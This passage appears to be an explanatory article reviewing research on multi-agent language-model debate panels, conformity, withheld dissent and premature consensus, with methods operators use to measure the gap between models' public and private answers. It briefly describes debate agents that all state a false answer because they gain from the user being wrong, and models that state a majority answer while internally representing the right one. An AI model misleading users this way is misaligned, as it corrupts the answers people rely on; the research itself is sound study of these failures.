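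A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the contractor says "low" when the cost is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The client then budgets 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. At a cost of 0.3 the contractor wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so both reports are equally good. The contractor does better with "low" at any lower cost and with "high" at any higher cost, and so has no reason to lie about which range the cost is in.

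Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker in such a situation always, in effect, reports only which range the truth lies in. In this example, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias, according to Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024). A bias of 0.01 therefore allows up to seven ranges, a bias of 0.1 allows up to two, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the client can learn nothing.

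The contractor's report of "high" is true and doesn't mislead the client, but it leaves out most of what the contractor knows. Leaving this out has the same effect as rounding in the dice example, where two people could agree without pooling their evidence.

Panel members would have a motive to misreport if they gained from having their own answers chosen. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyzes agents that all know which of two answers is right. They take turns proposing answers and arguing for them, and the user then picks one. Each agent gains if the user picks its answer and, to a much smaller degree, if the user is wrong. The right answer is slightly easier to argue for.

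If these agents have perfect foresight, an even number of them will all tell the truth and an odd number will all give the false answer. With an even number, the two answers can tie, and the true one wins ties, so no agent gains by proposing the false one. With an odd number there are no ties, so the agents' slight preference for a mistaken user decides the outcome. No real panel reasons this exactly, but the example shows that a reward for winning can lead every agent to give a false answer. A private question from the user wouldn't expose these agents, because they are trying to influence the user.

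### Why Cowen and Hanson blame self-deception

Cowen and Hanson doubt that lying explains most human disagreement. People exaggerate for effect and treat some debates as sport, but they usually feel sure that they believe what they say, and it is hard to see how so many could be wrong about that.

Their charge of dishonesty instead concerns the self-favoring priors that people condemn in others but keep themselves. Self-deception protects these priors because someone who overrates her own judgment can always cite a past success or blame the other side, whereas a contradiction is hard to deny once another person points it out. Such beliefs also have uses whether or not they are true. The best salesmen believe in their product, and scientists who are too optimistic about a project may work harder on it.

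As evidence, Cowen and Hanson observe that academics who accept the theory of disagreement still disagree, even with one another. They also offer a rough calculation. If one person in 10,000 were an honest truth-seeker who followed the theory, and each of two billion people had 100 long conversations with random others, about 1,000 pairs of truth-seekers should have met, recognized each other and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases among cult members and fans. But they could easily have missed 1,000 pairs among two billion people, so the calculation doesn't show that honest truth-seekers are as rare as they conclude.

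A self-deceived person gives the same answer in private as in public, so an observer has to detect the self-deception by comparing her confidence with her track record, as calibration tests do for models.

### How much disagreement a small doubt allows

Nobody can be certain that everyone else is sincere, so an agreement theorem that required certainty would have little practical use. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced common knowledge with a weaker condition. Something is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. They proved that if two people share a prior and their opinions are common p-belief, those opinions differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit to 1 − p, which is 0.05 when p is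 0.95.

Neeman also gave an example that reaches the limit. In a lottery version with a p of 0.9, someone draws one of eleven tickets, and the claim is that it isn't number 11. Alice learns only whether it is number 11, and Bob learns only whether it is number 1. The ticket drawn is number 5.

- Alice knows that it isn't number 11, so her probability for the claim is 1.
- Bob knows that it isn't number 1. Nine of the ten remaining tickets make the claim true, so his probability is 0.9.

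For any ticket from 2 to 10, Alice would say 1 and Bob would say 0.9. Each assigns probability 0.9 to the ticket being in that range, so their opinions are common 0.9-belief, and those opinions differ by exactly 0.1.

No pair can differ by more, because each person gives a probability of at least p to the situations in which both have the required beliefs. Suppose the claim has probability m within those situations. Each person's opinion must then be at least p × m and can exceed that by no more than the remaining 1 − p, so the two opinions differ by at most 1 − p.

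Cowen and Hanson argue, partly from Monderer and Samet's theorem, that small doubts about honesty or mishearing allow only small disagreements. Two people with a common prior could differ by 40 percentage points only if p were 0.6 or lower, so mild suspicion can't explain the large disagreements people often have.

The limit applies to the opinions that people actually hold. It doesn't prevent them from stating the same answer while they hold different ones.

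### Public compliance and private acceptance

The best-known evidence that people do this comes from the line-judgment experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A participant had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several other people, who were working for Asch, agree on a plainly wrong answer. According to *The power of social influence*, the 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these trials on average, and a later review of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

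*Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about three-quarters of the participants in the experiments went along with the group at least once, but roughly two-thirds of all answers were independent. Textbooks still often present the experiments as proof that people conform.

A participant who repeated the wrong answer may have decided that the group was right or may only have wanted to avoid standing out. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) distinguishes people who conform outwardly to a norm without accepting it from people who come to accept it. Psychologists call these public compliance and private acceptance. Asch found that participants conformed significantly less often when they wrote their answers down while the others spoke aloud (recounted in *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*), so at least some of the conformity was public compliance.

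Most such studies compare one group of people who answer in public with another group who answer in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* argues that comparing each person's public and private answers would be more sensitive, because differences between people would no longer add noise to the result. This is hard to do with people because they remember what they have just said, but an operator can easily do it with a language model by asking the same question in two separate conversations.

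### A model of withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when withholding stops a panel from correcting a mistake. Their model has a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each member has a private answer and a public one, and its peers see only the public one. In every round:

1. Each member looks at the majority answer among the peers it can see.
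2. If that answer differs from the member's private one, the member states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate.
3. A member that does so also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability a, the internalization rate.
4. A member that states its own answer may reconsider it. The chance is proportional to the share of visible peers who disagree, and reaches a maximum of ρ when all of them do.
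5. A member that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

Reconsidering moves wrong members to the right answer at a rate of ρr and right members to the wrong answer at a rate of ρ(1 − r). The difference, ρ(2r − 1), is the net correction rate g. If members always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them (ρ = 1), and then get the answer right 80% of the time (r = 0.8), g is 0.6.

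Suppose 100 members of a very large panel privately have the right answer and almost everyone else is wrong. Let a be 0.5 and g be 0.6, as above.

| | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right members who state the wrong answer | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, members who also adopt it in private | 20 | 35 |
| Right members who state the right answer | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, members who reconsider and go wrong | 12 | 6 |
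| Wrong members who see the right answer and switch to it | 48 | 24 |
| Change in the number of right members | +16 | −17 |

With the lower withholding rate, the right answer spreads. With the higher one, it dies out. The gains and losses balance when c × a = (1 − c) × g, which gives the threshold

c* = g/(g + a).

Here the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Below it, discussion can correct a panel's wrong majority even if very few members start out right.

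The formula implies that withholding is more harmful when members come to adopt the answers they state insincerely. If they never do, a is 0 and the threshold rises to 1, so the right answer can still spread unless every dissenter stays silent. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, g is 0 and candor can't help. A panel whose members are all right stays right at any withholding rate, provided g is positive. The threshold exists only when each member sees at least three peers. A member that sees a single peer takes that peer's answer as the majority, so one right answer can't be outvoted.

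### Testing the model on hiring panels

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with hidden-profile tasks, in which only the members' private notes contain the evidence for the right answer. Five copies of a language model acted as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates, and the better candidate was the one with more positive findings overall. All five read the same briefing, which had three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, but their private notes differed.

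| Member | Findings in private notes (stronger–weaker) | Total the member sees (stronger–weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 4–1 | 5–4 |
| Uninformed | 2–1 | 3–4 |

Only the informed members should therefore have chosen the right candidate in the blind round. The researchers varied the number of informed members from zero to three. The combined notes always favored the right candidate. In each of three later rounds, a member stated its recommendation and could disclose one of its notes.

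The researchers asked for each member's private answer in a separate conversation. They gave the member the same briefing, its own notes, everything the panel had disclosed and the previous round's recommendations, and told it that nobody on the panel would ever see its response. They didn't ask for both answers in one reply because a model that has just given its public answer tends to give a matching private one.

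The experiment ran nine models under three conditions. One told members to answer honestly even if they contradicted everyone else, one added no instruction, and one told them that the team valued agreement and would judge them partly on cohesion. Members withheld more often as the pressure to agree increased. The gain from discussion, meaning the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the blind vote, was smaller in settings where c was further above its threshold. The same relationship appeared on HiddenBench, a separate set of hidden-profile tasks, and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required members to combine facts from several documents.

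The instructions may have changed more than the withholding rate, c, so Mansuri and colleagues also set c directly. After recording their predictions, they used software to replace the public answers of four models. When the software made every member state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published every member's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four. The other three were already giving the same answers in public and in private. Silencing dissent is clearly harmful, but the newer models had little hidden dissent to reveal on these tasks.

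The withholding rates in the study do not necessarily conflict with this result, because they define "withholding" broadly. The estimate of c counts every case in which a member's private answer differed from the majority's in one round and its public answer matched the majority's in the next. The member may have read new evidence in between and changed its mind. Withholding in the strict sense includes only the cases in which the private answer stayed different. If c is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for example, strict withholding occurs in 30% of the opportunities to dissent.

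When models that reason at length before answering changed their public answer, their private answer usually changed too, and the evidence they disclosed usually also supported the majority. These models withheld less than GPT-4o-mini, but their withholding rates stayed above their thresholds under every instruction because their high internalization rates lowered those thresholds.

Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for one model, increased the gain from discussion in all six models that the researchers tested this way. It had no consistent effect on withholding. Internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction rose. Reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own choice and keep back notes that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, though a weaker model, more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence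 less well but still gained more from discussion. These results don't show that panels work better without reasoning in general, because the task was simple enough for the design to fix how many members started with the right answer. On harder questions, switching reasoning off could worsen the blind answers by more than discussion then improves them.

Withholding also depended on the strength of a member's evidence. It was lowest on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option, and highest on the medical cases, where most private clues are neutral. A high rate of withholding isn't always a fault, because a member with a weak clue may be right to defer to four others.

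The formula ranks panels better than it predicts their results. Panels recovered from wrong majorities more often than the model predicts, because members disclosed decisive notes and the model includes only answers, not evidence. The researchers also found limited support for the model's assumption that visible dissent prompts members to reconsider. When they shuffled the amount of dissent in the transcripts, they found in only a minority of settings that members reconsidered in proportion to the dissent they faced. The net correction rate therefore measures how answers changed but doesn't establish that dissent was the cause.

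### What models represent after giving in

Researchers can also look behind a stated answer by examining the model's internal activity. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, but the word "Spain" never appears in the conversation.

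The model first answered alone, and the experiment used only questions it answered correctly. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. Ni and Zou applied a method called the Jacobian lens as the model began its second answer. The lens translates internal activity into words the model is disposed to produce. They recorded how often the original premise, here Spain, ranked in the top 100 of more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the premise appeared in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated entity.

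They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score when it gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score when it gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

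Many agents that said "Rome" were therefore still representing Spain. This also happened when the first answer was hidden, so they can't simply have inferred the country by rereading "Madrid". They could work out the premise again from the question while stating an answer that didn't fit that premise.

This doesn't show that the agents believed the answer was Madrid. A person can think of Spain and still sincerely conclude that the others must know something about the question that she missed. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer more strongly than agents that had merely seen one peer mention that answer. Ni and Zou could sometimes restore the original answer in the two Qwen models by strengthening the original premise, but doing so had no effect in Gemma and Llama. At the best setting, it worked in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for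 the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated premise.

A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. Ni and Zou ran a control in which a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular wrong entity whatever they believed. The agents obeyed, and the score for the original premise fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to 0.04 or less in the others, although the order gave them no reason to change their minds. An agent following an order may not work out the answer at all. An earlier version of the study tried to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter directly, but the method never ranked that letter first in 1,000 cases where the agent was stating a different one on instruction.

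Voting by internal readings also isn't more accurate than voting by stated answers. When three copies of each model debated freely, Ni and Zou defined each copy's hidden vote as the answer it represented most strongly. After one round of discussion, the stated votes were right 71–81% of the time, depending on the model, and the hidden votes 69–79%.

The most useful result for an operator may be that hiding the smaller Qwen model's first answer made it give in far more often. It gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. A private question that omits a member's earlier answer could therefore produce a different response for that reason alone. On the hiring panels of Mansuri and colleagues, the public prompt repeated the member's previous answer and the private prompt left it out, so part of the difference between public and private answers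 may have come from the prompts. On HiddenBench, both prompts included the previous answer, and the gain from discussion still fell as withholding rose above the threshold.

### Measuring the gap on a panel

An operator without access to a model's internal activity can still compare its public and private answers.

1. In each round after the blind round, ask every member the question in two separate conversations. Give both the same evidence, the same answers from peers and the same record of the member's own previous public answer.
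2. In one conversation, say that the panel will see the answer. In the other, say that it won't. Ask for the answer in the same format, and change nothing else.
3. Pass only the public answers to the panel, so that the promise of privacy is true.
4. Select the questions on which the member's previous private answer differed from the majority's. Count how often it now gives the majority's answer only in public, and how often only in private.
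5. Subtract the second count from the first.

The subtraction matters because a model that answers partly at random will sometimes give two different answers even if the audience has no effect. Chance should produce about as many mismatches in each direction, while withholding adds to only one of them. Suppose that on 200 such questions a member sides with the majority only in public 30 times and only in private 12 times. The raw withholding rate is 15%, but subtracting the 12 leaves 18 questions, so the estimated effect of the audience is 9%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the true effect is probably between 3% and 15%. With 50 questions and the same proportions, the operator couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

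The calculation should cover one member and one round at a time, because answers from different members or rounds on the same question are related. Mansuri and colleagues found that treating them as independent made their estimates look much more precise than they were. Several wordings of the promise of privacy are also worth trying, because a model may respond to a phrase in the prompt rather than to the absence of an audience.

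To compare a panel with its threshold, the operator also needs a and g, and estimating g requires questions with known answers. Mansuri and colleagues tested their method on simulated discussions. It identified the correct side of the threshold when a panel's withholding rate was far from it, but did no better than chance when the rate was at the threshold. They treat a panel's side as undecided if the margin of error includes the threshold, and an operator should do the same.

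If the gap is clearly above zero, the easiest remedy is to tell the models to value honest dissent over agreement. The operator can then repeat the measurement to see whether the gap has closed, and use the known-answer questions to check whether the final majority is right more often.

A gap near zero means each member gives the same answer with and without an audience. Members may have changed their private answers because of a good argument, or only because most of their peers disagreed with them.

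## Telling persuasion from premature consensus

A panel member can sincerely change its answer without a good reason. Carly had a good reason to change hers when Bob repeated his 1/3, and anyone who knew the two partitions could have checked it. When a panel of models converges, its operator needs to know whether the members changed their answers for similarly good reasons or reached premature consensus, meaning they agreed before anyone had weighed the evidence that could have changed the answer.

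The final answers look the same whether the members were persuaded or agreed prematurely. To tell which happened, the operator has to find out what the members would have answered after seeing none of what their peers wrote, and after seeing only some of it.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

Shu (2026) made both comparisons in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, first in a blind round and then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, every judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, without names and in random order. Shu determined the right answers by running every program on a full set of tests.

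All seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round on 291 of the programs.

| Round | Unanimous | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of the convergence happened in the first exchange. Excluding ties, 96.3% of the flips in that exchange went toward the majority the judge saw among its peers.

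Many of these flips corrected a judge's mistake. The blind vote was split on 176 of the 291 programs, and the majority was right on 160 of those, so a judge that joined the majority usually ended up right. But the blind vote had already decided those 160 programs correctly, and the panel's decision improved for only two programs.

The panel also lost its record of dissent. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the last round, the majority was wrong on 22, and all seven judges agreed on every one. Shu concludes that debate erased a warning that had covered two-thirds of the errors. But dissent was a weak sign of error on these programs. The majority was wrong on 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, so checking every split vote would have caught few more errors than checking the same number of programs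 at random. Close votes were more informative. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 with 4–3 votes and on 85.5% of the rest.

Close votes are also the only ones that a single extra vote can change. Shu replaced each judge in turn with the result of a small set of tests. This corrected the decision on two programs in the blind round and made no correct decision wrong. It changed no decisions after any of the debate rounds.

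### What each control shows

Shu then reran the first exchange from the same blind verdicts, changing what the judges saw. The results cover the 280 programs that were usable in every version.

| What each judge saw before judging again | Unanimous afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing from its peers, only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Its peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
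| Its peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

In the blind round, 43.2% of these programs had unanimous verdicts. The second look alone therefore produced 80% of the rise that full debate produced, although the judges had no contact with one another. Agreement of that kind can arise without persuasion or conformity. Some blind verdicts may be slips that a judge doesn't repeat, and judges with similar habits may settle on the same verdict when they look again.

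This result also weakens the 96.3% figure. The second look changed only about a tenth of all verdicts, yet it made many programs unanimous. That could only happen if most of the flips went toward the majority, which the judges couldn't see. A flip toward the majority is therefore poor evidence that the majority caused it.

The second look and the debate may still have changed different verdicts, since the comparison covers only totals, not individual flips. The size of the effect also varies between panels. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, reconsidering alone united a much smaller share of the divided panels.

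Each random verdict had a 0.82 probability of being "correct", whatever the program. Shu reports that 89.5% of the flips in this version followed the random majority and concludes that the labels steered the judges. But at that probability, about 99% of the majorities shown were "correct", excluding ties. The figure therefore shows little more than that about nine in ten flips went from "incorrect" to "correct", and that share may have been just as high in the second look. A fairer test would make the random verdicts "incorrect" half the time.

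A judge that follows random verdicts may still be reasoning well. The theorem's reasoners change their minds after hearing only a number, because the number reveals evidence. They would also follow a false number if they had no reason to doubt it. The control shows how much a judge relies on its peers' verdicts, but whether it should depends on how independent the peers are.

Real verdicts without reasons raised unanimity 6 points above the second look, and adding the reasons raised it another 4.3 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 8.1. Only those 4.3 points depended on the reasons, and some of that increase may come from the longer prompt. The excerpts were short, so fuller arguments might have had a larger effect. One judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict, citing the vote rather than the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct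 implementation".

### The programs that dropped out

Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict. Only 323 of the 600 programs remained after the first exchange, and the losses weren't random. The blind vote had been 4–3 on 31.1% of the 277 dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of the rest. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

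Losses like these can distort a comparison between rounds. The blind vote was unanimous on 25.0% of all 600 programs, and the next vote was unanimous on 93.8% of the remaining programs. But the remaining programs were easier to agree on from the start, so comparing those two figures overstates the effect of the exchange by about 13 points. Shu avoids this error by following the same programs through every round.

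However, the programs followed throughout are not necessarily typical. Of the 98 programs with a 4–3 blind vote, 86 dropped out in the first exchange. On the remaining 12, debate corrected the majority twice and never made a correct majority wrong. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about easy programs but almost none about close decisions, where an operator would most want to know whether discussion helps. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Unanimity rose in much the same way when that model was excluded, but the other six judges still gave complete results on only 298 programs.

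A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems is consistent with the main result. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

### Sorting flips by cause and result

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used similar controls but tracked individual changes of answer. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conversations, once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasons. The researchers sorted the resulting 5,200 cases by the least information that changed the copy's answer.

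| What changed the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers, but not reconsidering alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons, but neither of the above | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The last two rows count only cases where a model switched to an answer that a peer had given. Hao and colleagues call the second row "strict conformity", but some of these switches may be due to chance. On another set of questions, two identical blind calls to GPT-4o gave different answers 22.4% of the time, so a copy that kept its answer in one solo run might have changed it in the next.

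Changes that depended on the peers' reasons were slightly more often harmful than helpful. The majority was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions in the blind round and on 77.4% after the copies had read one another's reasons. Reconsidering alone also brought the majority to 77.4% and used far fewer tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, full discussion corrected 107 majority decisions but made 107 others wrong.

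The copies still responded to whether an answer was right. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a copy agreed with three of its peers and the fourth disagreed. Among copies that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 18.9% switched to the lone dissenter's answer when it was right and 6.3% when it was wrong. They were therefore three times as likely to adopt a right answer as a wrong one with the same support. Adding reasons didn't help the right dissenter, as the switch rates were then 14.8% for a right answer and 6.5% for a wrong one.

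Copies that were right but had no peer on their side rarely kept their answer after reading the others' reasons. Of the 98 such copies that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 94 switched to a wrong one. In about half of the cases where a copy was wrong, no peer had the right answer, so none could correct it.

Bad reasons can also persuade. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed a model a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions chosen because GPT-4o was prone to such errors.

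| What the peer gave with its wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models responded more to an argument about the question than to general remarks, so the argument persuaded them and they were not just deferring to another opinion. But the argument was wrong. An operator who finds that a panel converged because of reasons still has to check whether those reasons are correct.

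Discouraging members from following their peers isn't enough to solve the problem. Hao and colleagues prompted independent thinking in the copies most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes of answer became less common, but so did helpful ones, and accuracy didn't measurably improve.

### Why counts of harmful flips differ

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found more flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues found. Its panels drew on GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After two rounds of debate, the majority vote was less accurate than the blind vote in 21 of 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell for all ten panels. The largest loss and the largest gain both came on a test of general knowledge, where a panel of one Llama and two Mistrals lost 12 points and a panel with one copy of each model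 gained 5.6.

The two studies may differ partly because their members started with different shares of right answers. If members begin with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones flip, the panel makes eight harmful flips and six helpful ones. It loses accuracy even though wrong answers were three times as likely to change. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the copies disagreed, where just 37% of the blind answers were right, so their panels had more to gain. An operator therefore needs the counts to see what discussion did to accuracy and the rates to see whether members can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

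*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* also found that members were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce these flips. But the study has no condition in which members reconsider alone, so it can't show how many right answers they would have abandoned anyway.

That number depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In Hao and colleagues' tests, on questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers. In another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer" again and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". If the control prompt is worded differently from the debate prompt, researchers can therefore mistake the effect of the wording for the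 effect of the peers.

### When opinions leave their starting range

Probabilities can show movement that answers don't. The simplest account of conformity is the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly moves part of the way toward the others' average opinion. If two people start at 0.4 and 0.6 and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other in every round, they are at 0.45 and 0.55 after the first round and converge on 0.5.

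The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness by pulling each person back toward her first opinion. If that first opinion gets a weight of 0.2 in every round, the same two people settle at about 0.47 and 0.53 instead of agreeing. In both models, their opinions always stay between 0.4 and 0.6, because an average lies between the numbers that go into it.

In Pokharel and Dantu's diagnosis experiment, copies of Llama often exceeded this limit. In 77% of Llama runs, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with 23% of runs for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. In one Llama run, the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The difference between the models depends on the threshold, because each exceeded the starting range by at least 0.02 in about three-quarters of its runs.

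Ideal reasoners could have done this, unlike copies that only averaged their opinions. Abigail and Benjamin both began at 90% and would have moved to nearly 99% on learning that they had seen different coin flips. But the copies had all read the same symptoms, so they had no separate evidence to combine. A copy that raised its probability because its neighbor agreed would have counted the same symptoms twice.

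The copies may also have changed their opinions because they reread the symptoms, and the changes didn't make Llama more accurate than the other two models. Its panels favored the correct disease at the end of 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others. When opinions leave their starting range, simple averaging can't be the whole explanation, but that doesn't show that anyone learned anything.

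### Agreement in words

Members can also sound as if they are converging when their answers haven't changed. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of a small Llama model debate 362 contested topics, one as an analyst who relied on evidence and the other as an ethicist, without telling them to agree. The average similarity of their final statements was 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, where 1 means practically the same meaning. Reza takes this as a natural tendency toward consensus. But two statements on the same topic can score high while taking opposite sides, so the score doesn't establish that either copy changed its answer. Personas also affected the results, as two copies of gpt-oss-20b that played contrarians under a neutral moderator often ended far apart.

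Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded agreement and answers separately. Panels of two or three recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discussed 50 opinion questions with fixed options. Members reported strong agreement with their peers in 71–96% of replies when prompts asked for a friendly tone, and in 10–19% when prompts asked for a hostile one. Yet members finished with their original choice in 92–97% of comparisons, whatever the mix of models.

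These models look much less compliant than the older ones on factual questions, but they may have had little to disagree about. Even without instructions about tone, they strongly agreed with most of what they read. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose its partner, the partner changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

The clearest sign of a real change was an explicit concession. When a peer objected and a member strongly agreed with the objection, the member switched options in 55–100% of cases, depending on the mix of models, though each mix had only 16 to 20 such cases. Members that kept disagreeing switched in about 3% of cases or fewer. In one concession, a member changed its option after a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which is a reason a reader can check.

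### When discussion corrects mistakes

The strongest evidence for discussion comes from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which used logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either, and the panel has to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each panel member first solved the whole puzzle alone. The panel then discussed one character at a time, and members could revise their answer for that character before moving to the next.

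| Characters in the puzzle | Majority right before | Majority right after | Average member right before | Average member right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

Before the discussion, the majority did worse than the average member, so members with the right solution must often have been outvoted. Discussion corrected many of those votes. The models could check any proposed solution against the characters' statements, which probably helped. But the experiment didn't test a model going through the characters again alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

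Even here, most members that began a discussion in a wrong majority did not reach the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6% in one panel. Members that began in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Changes from a wrong majority to the right answer were rare, but of all the changes between rounds they had the strongest association with a correct final solution.

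In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify the errors in 3,211 failed discussions on subjects that included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The two most common errors were persisting with a wrong framing of the question despite correction (62.1% of the failed discussions) and premature consensus (59.6%). Errors peaked in the second round, when members first saw one another's answers.

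Pitre and colleagues then compared failures with 500 successful discussions. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. They conclude that failed panels differ mainly in not recovering from their mistakes. However, the model that labeled the failures was told that they had failed, while the one that labeled the successes wasn't told the outcome. In another set of 304 discussions, half of them successful, the labeling model was never told the outcome. Premature consensus was about equally common in those successes and failures, so early agreement alone is not a sign of error.

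The same data contain many corrections. The first majority was wrong in about 61% of discussions, and the panel recovered in a third of those. It lost a right majority only about 9% of the time. Results varied by subject. On medical questions, panels recovered from about 60% of wrong majorities, while on ethical judgments more right majorities became wrong than wrong ones became right. The medical figure calls for caution, because the first majority was right on only 7% of those multiple-choice questions, far below chance. Many first replies may have contained no usable answer, so some of the recoveries may be panels filling in a missing answer rather than correcting a mistake.

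Access to evidence mattered more than panel size. Letting panels look up documents cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts, while increasing panels from three members to seven did not significantly improve it. These results and those from the logic puzzles suggest that discussion corrects the most errors when members can check a claim against something other than one another's opinions.

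### Reading a panel that has converged

An operator can apply these comparisons to a panel by using a few hundred questions with known answers. Wrong decisions may be rare, and Shu's 291 programs produced only 24 in the blind round.

1. Save each member's blind answer and reasons. If a reply is unreadable, ask again, and if that fails, record the answer as missing and keep the question. Compare rounds only on the same questions, and report how the blind vote had split on any that dropped out.
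2. Add a solo run that starts from the same blind answers and uses the debate prompt with only the peers' material removed. Repeat it at least once, because a single run misses some of the changes that members would have made anyway.
3. Run a third version that shows the peers' answers but not their reasons. If it produces as much agreement as the full discussion, the reasons weren't needed for that agreement.
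4. Sort the flips in each version by whether they went toward or away from the majority, and by whether they went from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. Report the counts, and also divide each count by the number of answers that could have changed in that way.
5. Compare right and wrong minorities of the same size. If a lone dissenter wins over 19% of the others when it is right and 6% when it is wrong, as in Hao and colleagues' test, the members can recognize a right answer to some extent. If the two rates are equal, the members are only counting heads.
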